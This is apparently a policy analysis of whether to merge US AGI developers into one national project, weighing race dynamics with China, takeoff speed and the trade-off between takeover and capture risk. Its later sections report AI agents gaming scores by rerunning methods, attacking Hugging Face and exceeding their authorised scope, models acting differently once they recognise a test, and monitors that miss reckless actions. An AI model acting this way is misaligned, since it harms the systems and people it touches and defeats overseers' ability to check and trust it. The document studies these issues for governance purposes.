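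Rendall and colleagues also reach a mixed conclusion. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if the other side's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. They also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous, even if neither side planned to attack a data centre.

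### Is China racing?

A national project would most clearly provoke China if China weren't already trying to reach AGI first. Rendall and his co-authors think China isn't obviously trying to, at least in public, and they don't see secrecy and technology controls comparable to those of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States, including some companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

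Chinese policy has more visibly emphasised using AI throughout the economy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption for new kinds of AI devices and AI agents by 2027. RAND's modellers also mention that China may care more about spreading AI widely, while the United States concentrates on frontier models. If so, China may lose less by coming second than Americans assume, which would weaken its incentive to accelerate.

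This evidence is far from conclusive. Some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI, and a shortage of advanced chips could hide a country's desire to race. A secret government programme would also try to leave few public signs, though it would struggle to hide very large data centres. American behaviour is inconsistent too. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on capable chips, including by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

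The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project suggests that China might react in stages. Stalin approved a small bomb programme during the war, after his spies had reported on British and American work, but he made it a top priority only in August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Similarly, announcing an American AGI project might lead China to pool some of its chips and tighten its secrecy, while a dramatic success could cause a much stronger reaction.

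The Soviet Union had few resources to spare in 1943 because it was fighting for survival, so its slow start on an atomic bomb may not help predict how a prosperous China would respond. Beijing could order its leading AI companies to pool their compute fairly quickly, which would cancel at least part of the lead the United States had gained by merging its AI projects.

### The dialogue of September 2026

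After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. In a statement on 26 September, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

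The incident channel could be useful soon. If agents from a secret American government project attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, China would have to decide whether the attack was an accident or sabotage. The United States would need a quick way to explain, and China would need some reason to believe the explanation. That reason would be harder to provide if the agents belonged to a military programme than to a company that outside investigators could visit.

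The dialogue could help the governments compare their estimates of the danger, which are the deciding factor in RAND's model. But talking does not limit what either country may build, and the announced arrangements do not include inspections that would let each side detect cheating. Launching a national project now could undermine the talks if China saw it as preparation for a sprint. Washington might instead hope to get better terms by threatening a merger, although China could respond by preparing its own.

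### An international project as a remedy

If a national project is alarming because one country would control it, other countries could share control. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written much of Forethought's work on the subject, sees this as a way to keep any one country or leader from gaining unchecked power through AGI. He also recognises serious drawbacks, since governments may not agree to the project in time, and committees of states decide slowly, which could let a less careful developer overtake the project.

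An international project would address the commitment problem more directly than a promise could. Members with votes, staff on site and a guaranteed share of the benefits would have less to fear from the project's success and less reason to attack it, since they would partly own it. In RAND's model, their share would raise B and so reduce the gain from racing. The reliability of these assurances would depend partly on where the data centres were.

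The project could limit its monopoly to the most dangerous kinds of advanced AI, such as systems that could automate AI research, as MacAskill suggests in *International AI projects and differential AI development* (2026). Countries could keep competing in medicine, education and most other uses. Rival states would find this easier to accept than a complete monopoly, but someone would have to decide where a powerful coding assistant becomes an automated AI researcher.

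The hardest choice is whether to include China in the project. A coalition of American allies would be easier to form and would protect its members from each other, but China might find it even more threatening than an American project. Intelsat, Forethought's preferred model, had this problem. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. A similar split over AGI would leave two projects racing each other, whereas the two satellite networks could coexist peacefully.

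Including China in the project would remove much of its reason to attack or race, but each government would have to trust the other with the technology it least wants its rival to have. The United States proposed a similar arrangement in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first. Neither would accept the risk of going first, and the plan failed.

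A less ambitious agreement would let each country keep its own developers, without merging them, but limit the largest training runs and allow inspections. Inspectors would have to see enough to catch cheating without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for superintelligence, because developing it would need enormous data centres that countries could keep separate from those running military AI. That separation is less clear if companies train their commercial models in the same buildings. Rendall and his co-authors also expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so inspections would work best while frontier training still needs huge numbers of chips.

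## How the speed of AI progress changes the comparison

The faster AI progresses, the bigger the advantage a developer gains from a lead of a few months, and the less time everyone else has to respond. At roughly the current pace, several competing companies can probably keep each other in check. If AI begins improving itself very quickly, one company could leave the others behind within weeks, and the race would end with a single dominant project that nobody had planned.

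### How AI could speed up its own development

AI developers already use AI to write code, run experiments and choose between research ideas. Better AI makes this work more productive, which leads to better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the extreme version of this loop an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would certainly follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

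The analysis considers whether progress would keep accelerating if developers added no more staff or chips. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many separate tests. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last one and makes AI research 15 per cent more productive. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year, so 15 per cent more effort should eventually make algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. This raises the next model's score by about one point (6.5 × 0.15), so each one-point gain leads to another. Progress would accelerate if each point raised productivity by more than 15 per cent, and the effect would fade if the increase were smaller.

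Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that engineers' productivity rises by about 9 per cent, compounded, for each point that recent models' scores increase. They base this on a 2026 report from Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. If it was twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent per point.

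The threshold is uncertain too. By some estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still grew only threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress probably isn't self-sustaining yet but could soon become so, because each new point seems to help research more than the last.

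Other measurements support this. When Anthropic compared decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Epoch AI examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2 per cent to 8 per cent in a year. Epoch AI's evidence depends less on a company's own account, but writing more code doesn't necessarily mean making more discoveries.

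### What could slow it down

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, emphasizes the generation time, which is the time one pass around the loop takes. Designing a better way of training models takes months, and designing new chipmaking machines can take decades. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but those improvements probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Ord proves that, however large each improvement is, capability can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

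He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI replaced human researchers, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year.

A shortage of chips could slow the loop. Experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, so a thousand extra AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips. Many past improvements in algorithms helped the largest training runs most, and future improvements may achieve little without more compute. Local opposition has already limited data-centre construction, and at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

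Data is another limit, since AI improves most easily at tasks that a computer can score, such as mathematics and programming. It might therefore become extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at running a business or judging which research is worth doing. Some gains are also limited because little room for improvement remains. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

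A merger could loosen several of these limits. One project would have more chips for its experiments, and its teams could use each other's discoveries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that sharing improvements between organisations can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying even when no single organisation's is. A merged project whose teams shared everything might therefore reach self-amplifying progress sooner than five secretive companies would. Sharing would weaken the teams' incentive to race, but people who want a merger to slow AI down would also need to limit the project's speed.

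### The arithmetic of a lead

If capability doubles every D months, a developer that leads a rival by L months has 2^(L/D) times the rival's capability. "Capability" here means whatever quantity is growing, such as the amount of research a developer's AI systems can do.

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times ahead | 1.5 times | 2 times |
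| 4 months | 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 11 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times | 4,096 times |

The length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own now doubles about every four months, according to the website Globaia. The same three-month lead would therefore mean much more if progress became four times as fast.

Suppose five companies compete and four of them are each three months behind the leader. Suppose also that what grows is research labour, which can be added across companies. The four together have 2.4 times as much as the leader if each company's labour doubles every four months, but only half as much if it doubles every month. The leader has more than all four combined once the doubling time falls below six weeks.

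A lead also grows if AI speeds up the leader's research first. Suppose each developer's research becomes ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level, and the leader reaches that level three months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the original pace.

These ratios don't translate directly into power. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in roughly a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. An eightfold lead could decide a war or hardly matter, depending on what the number measures.

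### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A large lead could be temporary. If every project's progress levels off at about the same capability, a rival three months behind will reach that point three months after the leader, unless the leader has used the time to stop the rival. A leader able to do that would have a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* defines as enough superiority, technological or otherwise, to dominate the world completely. The note suggests that such a project might disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or use sabotage, persuasion or force to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

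According to the note, a project is more likely to pull ahead if AI progress is fast, lasts a long time and requires little from outsiders. A project that improves its AI through software alone, on chips it already owns, could pull ahead without anyone's help. One that needs new chips at every step would still depend on foreign suppliers.

Rendall and colleagues describe two limits on the advantage from leading in AI. Brilliant designs still have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect, and some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Espionage would be less of a limit for a single project with excellent security. Protecting the model weights from spies would also preserve the project's advantage over everyone else, including the government's allies and the public.

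In their comparison for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson argue that outside supervision and their model-sharing rules, if carried out well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely, though they admit that the leader would still be hugely powerful. These measures would also have to be in place before a fast takeoff began. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold during six months spent drafting a sharing rule.

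### How close the developers are

No developer has recently held a long lead in public models. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

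Those 17 changes include companies replacing their own models. Globaia, using the same index, counts only 12 changes between laboratories since March 2023. If both counts are right, a company replaced its own model in at least five of the 17, so competition is somewhat less intense than it would appear from the larger count.

| Who is behind | Average gap | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, behind the best closed ones | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
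| Best open-weight model on cyber tasks, behind the best closed ones | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Chinese models, behind American ones | 7 months (range 4–14) | Since 2023 |

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says their gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The four-month gap corresponds to eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The figure for the larger cyber gap comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the Chinese figures come from its comparison of the two countries.

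These figures describe only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, so a company can be months further ahead than the public record shows. Hidden leads would matter most if AI research sped up.

### If takeoff is slow

In a slow takeoff, rival companies stay close enough in capability to expose each other's faults while those faults are still fairly harmless, and to restrain a company that abuses its position. If capability doubled every four months, even an open-weight model four months behind would be half as capable as the leading model.

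Consolidation would give up all of this to reduce racing. A government in a slow takeoff would also have time to reduce racing in other ways, by passing common speed limits and improving them after accidents. In this respect, consolidation does more harm than good. However, a badly run single project would be less dangerous in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because Congress might still have time to break it up.

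### If takeoff is fast

A fast takeoff weakens the main objection to a single project, which is that it concentrates power. Without a merger, power might become just as concentrated in whichever company was ahead when AI began to improve itself. That company might be ahead because it had spent less on safety, and the government might then take it over in haste. On this view, a planned merger is safer because it lets Congress choose the project's leaders and write its rules before the project is powerful enough to ignore them.

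Fast progress may instead favor a race, because a single project would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. A president or director who captured the project just before a fast takeoff would have no domestic competitor even a few months behind. Inspectors might need weeks to discover the capture and courts months to act, by which time the project could be too powerful to stop. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. In a race between companies, the winner is harder to capture beforehand because nobody knows which company it will be.

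A fast takeoff could strengthen the arguments both for and against a single project, because neither competitors nor inspectors could keep up. It increases both the value of a well-designed project and the danger of a badly designed one. It favours consolidation only if, before takeoff begins, the government can build a project that would resist capture. Competition is more likely to restrain the leader if the leading companies are weeks rather than months apart.

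A rule that slowed the takeoff would help in either case. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability growth. If such a limit kept capability from doubling more than once every four months, a developer with a three-month lead would be at most 1.7 times as capable as its nearest competitor, and competitors could still check each other. Amodei proposes that companies wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, though each could still be a large improvement.

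### Is consolidation inevitable?

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rising training costs or national security concerns must lead to a single project. A monopoly might be cheaper than several developers because it would pay for training only once, but they think competition could produce enough innovation to offset the duplicated spending.

The argument for inevitability is strongest if self-improving AI gives the leading project a decisive advantage in a fast takeoff, because a government would have little time to adopt the supervision and sharing rules that could prevent it.

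Hadshar and Davidson's argument that consolidation is not inevitable is persuasive if takeoff is slow. If takeoff is fast, their argument shows that a government could prevent consolidation but leaves open whether it would. The small gap between the leading companies today is only modest evidence either way, because the best available estimate is that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining when that gap was observed.

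### When to consolidate

Merging the projects early would leave time to train inspectors, test the oversight board and correct its mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low. But the country would go without competition for longer, perhaps needlessly if takeoff turned out to be slow, and other governments would have more time to respond with projects of their own.

Waiting would let the government learn how fast AI is improving and how hard alignment is, but the evidence could arrive too late. Ord describes a simple model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. A merger that took a year would have to begin by the end of the second doubling,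 when computers were only four times as fast as at the start. Ord doubts that the time between generations could shrink to zero, but even a much milder acceleration could leave too little time for a merger that began only once everyone agreed it was necessary.

A third option is to pass a law now that would start the merger only if AI crossed a stated threshold, such as a certain gain in research productivity from each new model or a generation time below a certain number of weeks. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, which would make the second threshold easier to monitor.

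Neither measure would give reliable warning. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and can also be rapid without being self-amplifying. A threshold might therefore trigger the merger too late if it is set high, or unnecessarily if it is set low.

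Two thresholds for AI progress would be better than one. Crossing the lower one would start preparations that are useful whether or not a merger follows, such as placing inspectors in every company and improving security. Crossing the higher one would start the merger. An independent body would have to decide when AI had crossed either threshold, because companies that wanted to stay separate would have reason to understate their progress, and a president who wanted control would have reason to exaggerate it.

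The law would also need to settle in advance what each company would receive. If it put whichever company was ahead at the threshold in charge of the others, every company would have a new reason to race.

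## How the difficulty of alignment changes the comparison

If alignment is easy, competing companies will probably manage it without a merger, and if it's impossible, even the most careful project will fail. A merger could help most between those extremes, where extra time and care could prevent an AI takeover. Whether that benefit outweighs the greater risk of capture depends on how likely a takeover is and how much a merger would reduce that likelihood.

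### From easy to practically impossible

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic one, developers can largely align advanced AI with existing techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The main dangers are then misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

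Extra time is worth little in the optimistic scenario. In the intermediate scenario, its value depends heavily on how hard alignment is. At the easier end, Anthropic expected to make progress by refining its existing techniques, and a few months might be enough for that. At the harder end, its best hope was mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what the numbers inside a model do and could take many years. In the pessimistic scenario, extra time helps only if people use it to stop development.

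Anthropic warned that developers may be unable to tell the pessimistic scenario from the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that they should assume the worst is possible until they have good evidence against it. Researchers disagree widely about the risk. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a review by Rose Hadshar from the same year, which concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

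### Takeover risk against capture risk

Let t be the chance of an AI takeover, and k the chance that someone captures the technology if there is no takeover. The total risk is t + (1 − t)k. The figures below are invented to illustrate the trade-off, with k at 3 per cent in a race and 8 per cent in a single project.

| Alignment is | Takeover risk, race | Takeover risk, single project | Total risk, race | Total risk, single project |
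|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 9.4% |
| Hard | 50% | 35% | 51.5% | 40.2% |
| Nearly impossible | 95% | 93% | 95.2% | 93.6% |

In the easy case, the merger removes half a percentage point of takeover risk and adds about five points of capture risk, so the race is safer. In the hard case, it removes 15 points of takeover risk, which easily outweighs the added capture risk. In the last case, the single project is slightly safer, but no sensible government would accept the risk of either option.

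The 15-point reduction in the hard case is a cut of 30 per cent. If a merger always cut takeover risk by that proportion, a single project would be safer whenever the takeover risk in a race was above about 15 per cent. If it cut the risk by only 10 per cent, the threshold would be 35 per cent. When the takeover risk in a race is below about 5 per cent, even a merger that eliminated it would not be worthwhile in this model, because the added capture risk would exceed the takeover risk removed.

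These thresholds assume that a takeover and a capture are equally bad. If capture is half as bad, perhaps because people might eventually overthrow a dictator, the 15 per cent threshold falls to about 8 per cent. The model also keeps k the same however hard alignment is. In practice, easy alignment could make capture more likely, since AI systems that reliably follow instructions would also follow a captor's. This would strengthen the case for competition where alignment is easy.

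### When the hard case favours the race

In the hard case, a single project would lose its advantage if the probability of capture were above 25 per cent instead of 8, with the other figures unchanged. It would also lose its advantage if the merger made foreign rivals race harder and this raised the project's takeover risk from 35 per cent to above 47. Smaller increases would be enough if both risks rose together. The table shows the single project's total risk, to be compared with 51.5 per cent for the race.

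| Takeover risk, single project | Capture risk 8% | Capture risk 20% | Capture risk 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (no foreign response) | 40.2% | 48.0% | 54.5% |
| 42% (moderate response) | 46.6% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 48% (strong response) | 52.2% | 58.4% | 63.6% |

The single project is still safer than the race if the capture risk is 20 per cent and there is no foreign response, or if the capture risk is 8 per cent and the foreign response is moderate. But it is more dangerous than the race if the capture risk is 20 per cent and the foreign response is moderate. A high capture risk and a foreign response could easily occur together, because a government that sees a foreign rival speeding up has a reason to weaken the oversight that prevents capture.

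### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, in a Forethought post, is that consolidation is "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain and say nobody should be confident that it would be good. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They doubt that AI takeover is likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power, but they concede that it might be and haven't modelled the trade-off.

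In the model above, a 10 per cent takeover risk gives the race a total risk of 12.7 per cent. A single project would have to cut takeover risk roughly in half, to 5.1 per cent, to match that total. So their verdict is reasonable given their estimate. One commenter replied that the argument seemed to depend on that estimate, because it matters which humans hold power only if humans still hold it. The factor (1 − t) in the formula accounts for this.

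Besides the estimate, their verdict rests on their expectation that a merger would do little to reduce takeover risk, because China would probably speed up and because regulation could limit the worst effects of racing between American companies. If a merger leaves t unchanged, competition is safer in the model however hard alignment is. To overturn the verdict, a critic therefore has to show both that alignment is hard and that a merger would make it more likely to succeed. Davidson later wrote that some conversations had made him more worried about race dynamics, though he still preferred two projects.

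Commenters who worried more about takeover disagreed about a merger. One argued that a merger would greatly slow the development of more capable systems, and that this mattered most. Another expected President Trump to put someone in charge who didn't understand or care about the danger, so that humanity would survive only if alignment was very easy. If that is right, the single project's t would be higher than the race's, and the difficulty of alignment would be a reason not to merge.

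Since 2025, prominent authors who think alignment is hard have mostly argued for slowing or stopping AI development rather than merging developers. Lifland, for example, has called for many years of slowdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors preparing for an internationally coordinated halt over an American national project. *AI 2027* comes closer to a case for consolidation in its slowdown ending, where one company gets its rivals' compute, but it does not present that ending as a recommendation.

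### The case for building nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, without knowing what goals this gives it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. An AI with almost any goal could achieve more by gaining resources and preventing people from switching it off. They conclude that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would come into conflict with humanity and win. Methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one that could defeat us, because there would be no second attempt.

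If this is right, who runs the project makes little difference. An accountable board could approve every step and still lose control of the AI at the end. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, with monitoring of the chips that frontier training needs. In the invented figures for the nearly impossible case, the risk is 95.2 per cent for a race and 93.6 per cent for a single project. A ban that failed half the time, and left the same risk as a race whenever it failed, would reduce the risk to about 48 per cent. The model leaves out the benefits of AI, so it can't justify a ban if alignment is easy.

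The weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is how confident they are that alignment will fail. Rendall and his co-authors take the danger seriously but say none of the catastrophic scenarios is inevitable. A ban would also limit what researchers could learn. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without such systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no amount of practice on weaker systems shows that a method will work on a superintelligence.

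In *AI #197* (December 2026), Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that nobody has a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, because there would be very strong pressure to hand control of the future to it. He thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep building one without such a plan or any reason to believe anyone could align it. This argument applies to a single project as much as to a race, though a single project's leaders might find it easier to agree on a plan.

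A merged project would be easier to stop than several companies, but its leaders might be less willing to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national project's leaders keep open the option of abandoning rapid AGI development if they find compelling evidence that they can't do it safely.

### Automated alignment research

Some of the most encouraging evidence on alignment comes from an experiment in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the result to design the next attempt. They couldn't train the small model to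 imitate a stronger one.

Each fault had three to five tests, and a method scored well only if it improved results on all of them. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

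The agents' best methods beat experienced human researchers' best ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas. On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, against 20 per cent for the ideas of six researchers, though the best human idea came much closer. The comparison wasn't equal, because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

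Future developers would need a weaker AI to align a stronger one, and a second experiment came closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72 per cent. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

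These results suggest that correcting a known and measurable fault may be fairly cheap. Anthropic also published the software for others to use. If most alignment problems are like this, several competing companies could each afford to fix them, which would weaken the case for a merger. But Chen and his co-authors warn that the agents have no test to improve against when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built one. Some faults may appear only when an AI agent works for days, so testing each fix could take many long runs. Alignment might then progress more slowly than capability, which would make extra time more valuable.

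They also found that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by rerunning the same method to get a better score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### What safety tests can miss

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. One model's perfect score is also weak evidence about the next model, since OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within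 its authorised scope.

Astra's behaviour is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's safety overview. The company relies mainly on alignment to prevent misbehaviour and uses monitoring as another layer of protection. If models become better behaved but harder to monitor, developers will have less warning when alignment fails.

Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that more capable models are better at noticing fake data or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, which is the opposite of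 the obvious worry that a model behaves well only while it thinks someone is watching.

The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. Their view of the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 23 per cent when they thought they should resist malicious instructions. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so it was still useful for comparing models, though much less so for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

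A small outside experiment found the more worrying pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a test of its behaviour. The same sentence had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The author did the work in a couple of days, tested the added sentence in only one environment, and calls the results very tentative.

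Evidence from real incidents is less open to this problem. Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 security incidents concludes that its models misread evidence that they were acting on real systems and were too willing to cause harm to finish a task. The audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Newer models did substantially better in a simulation of that incident, but still behaved badly at rates Anthropic found concerning.

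Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to escape oversight. The incidents are therefore evidence that models can be reckless, not that they have the hidden goals Yudkowsky and Soares fear. They also show that developers' tests can miss serious misalignment in models much weaker than a superintelligence.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. The evidence since then fits both views. It suggests that current techniques achieve something, but it can't rule out the pessimistic scenario, in which we would also expect early success. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success could make governments and companies complacent.

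### Would one project or several find out sooner?

Better evidence on how hard alignment is could reduce risk more than choosing between competition and a merger in advance. Suppose the model's hard case has a 15 per cent chance of being true and its easy case has an 85 per cent chance. The average risk is 11.9 per cent if the companies compete in both cases and 14.0 per cent if they merge in both. If the government could find out which case was true and merge the companies only in the hard one, the risk would fall to 10.2 per cent. This assumes the evidence would arrive early enough for a merger to work.

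Davidson thinks several developers are more likely than one to find convincing evidence that AI systems seek power by default. In the post's comments, he said there was almost no empirical evidence of this yet. He thought a clear demonstration would change attitudes at every developer and in government, and that leaving only one of the top five laboratories open, chosen at random, would make such a demonstration meaningfully less likely. That laboratory might lack the right researchers, or its leaders might prefer not to look. The commenter he was answering expected the evidence to remain unclear and disputed, in which case no single demonstration would settle the matter.

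Commercial developers also have evidence that a secret project would lack. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap between tests and real use because OpenAI had records of customers using its coding tool. A government laboratory without customers could study only its own staff's use of its models, and outsiders such as peralice could not test those models.

A single project could more easily confirm rare dangerous behaviour because it would have all the records together. Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs on average once in every million long tasks, and five companies each have records of 500,000 such tasks. The chance that at least one company sees it is 92 per cent, the same as for a merged project with all 2.5 million records. But people may dismiss a single case as a fluke. The merged project has a 71 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least twice, while the chance that at least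 one of the five companies does is only 38 per cent. A law requiring companies to share such cases would provide the same benefit without a merger.

A single project could also run slow and expensive tests that a company in a close race might skip. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks any national project should make assessing the difficulty of alignment a central priority. The project would track problems such as deception, cheating on tasks, and users' ability to bypass safeguards through prompting. Alignment would look easier if fixes kept working as models grew, and harder if the problems persisted. She thinks the project should also set clear measures and reassess its chances of success as its models become more capable.

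The leaders of a single project would have to believe a bad result even though it could end their project. A company's leaders have a similar reason to doubt such a result, but they can't stop a competitor from publishing it. Several developers are therefore more likely to show the public how hard alignment is, at least where short tests or ordinary use can reveal it. A single project might learn more about faults that take months to find, provided outside reviewers could see its results and publish the main findings.
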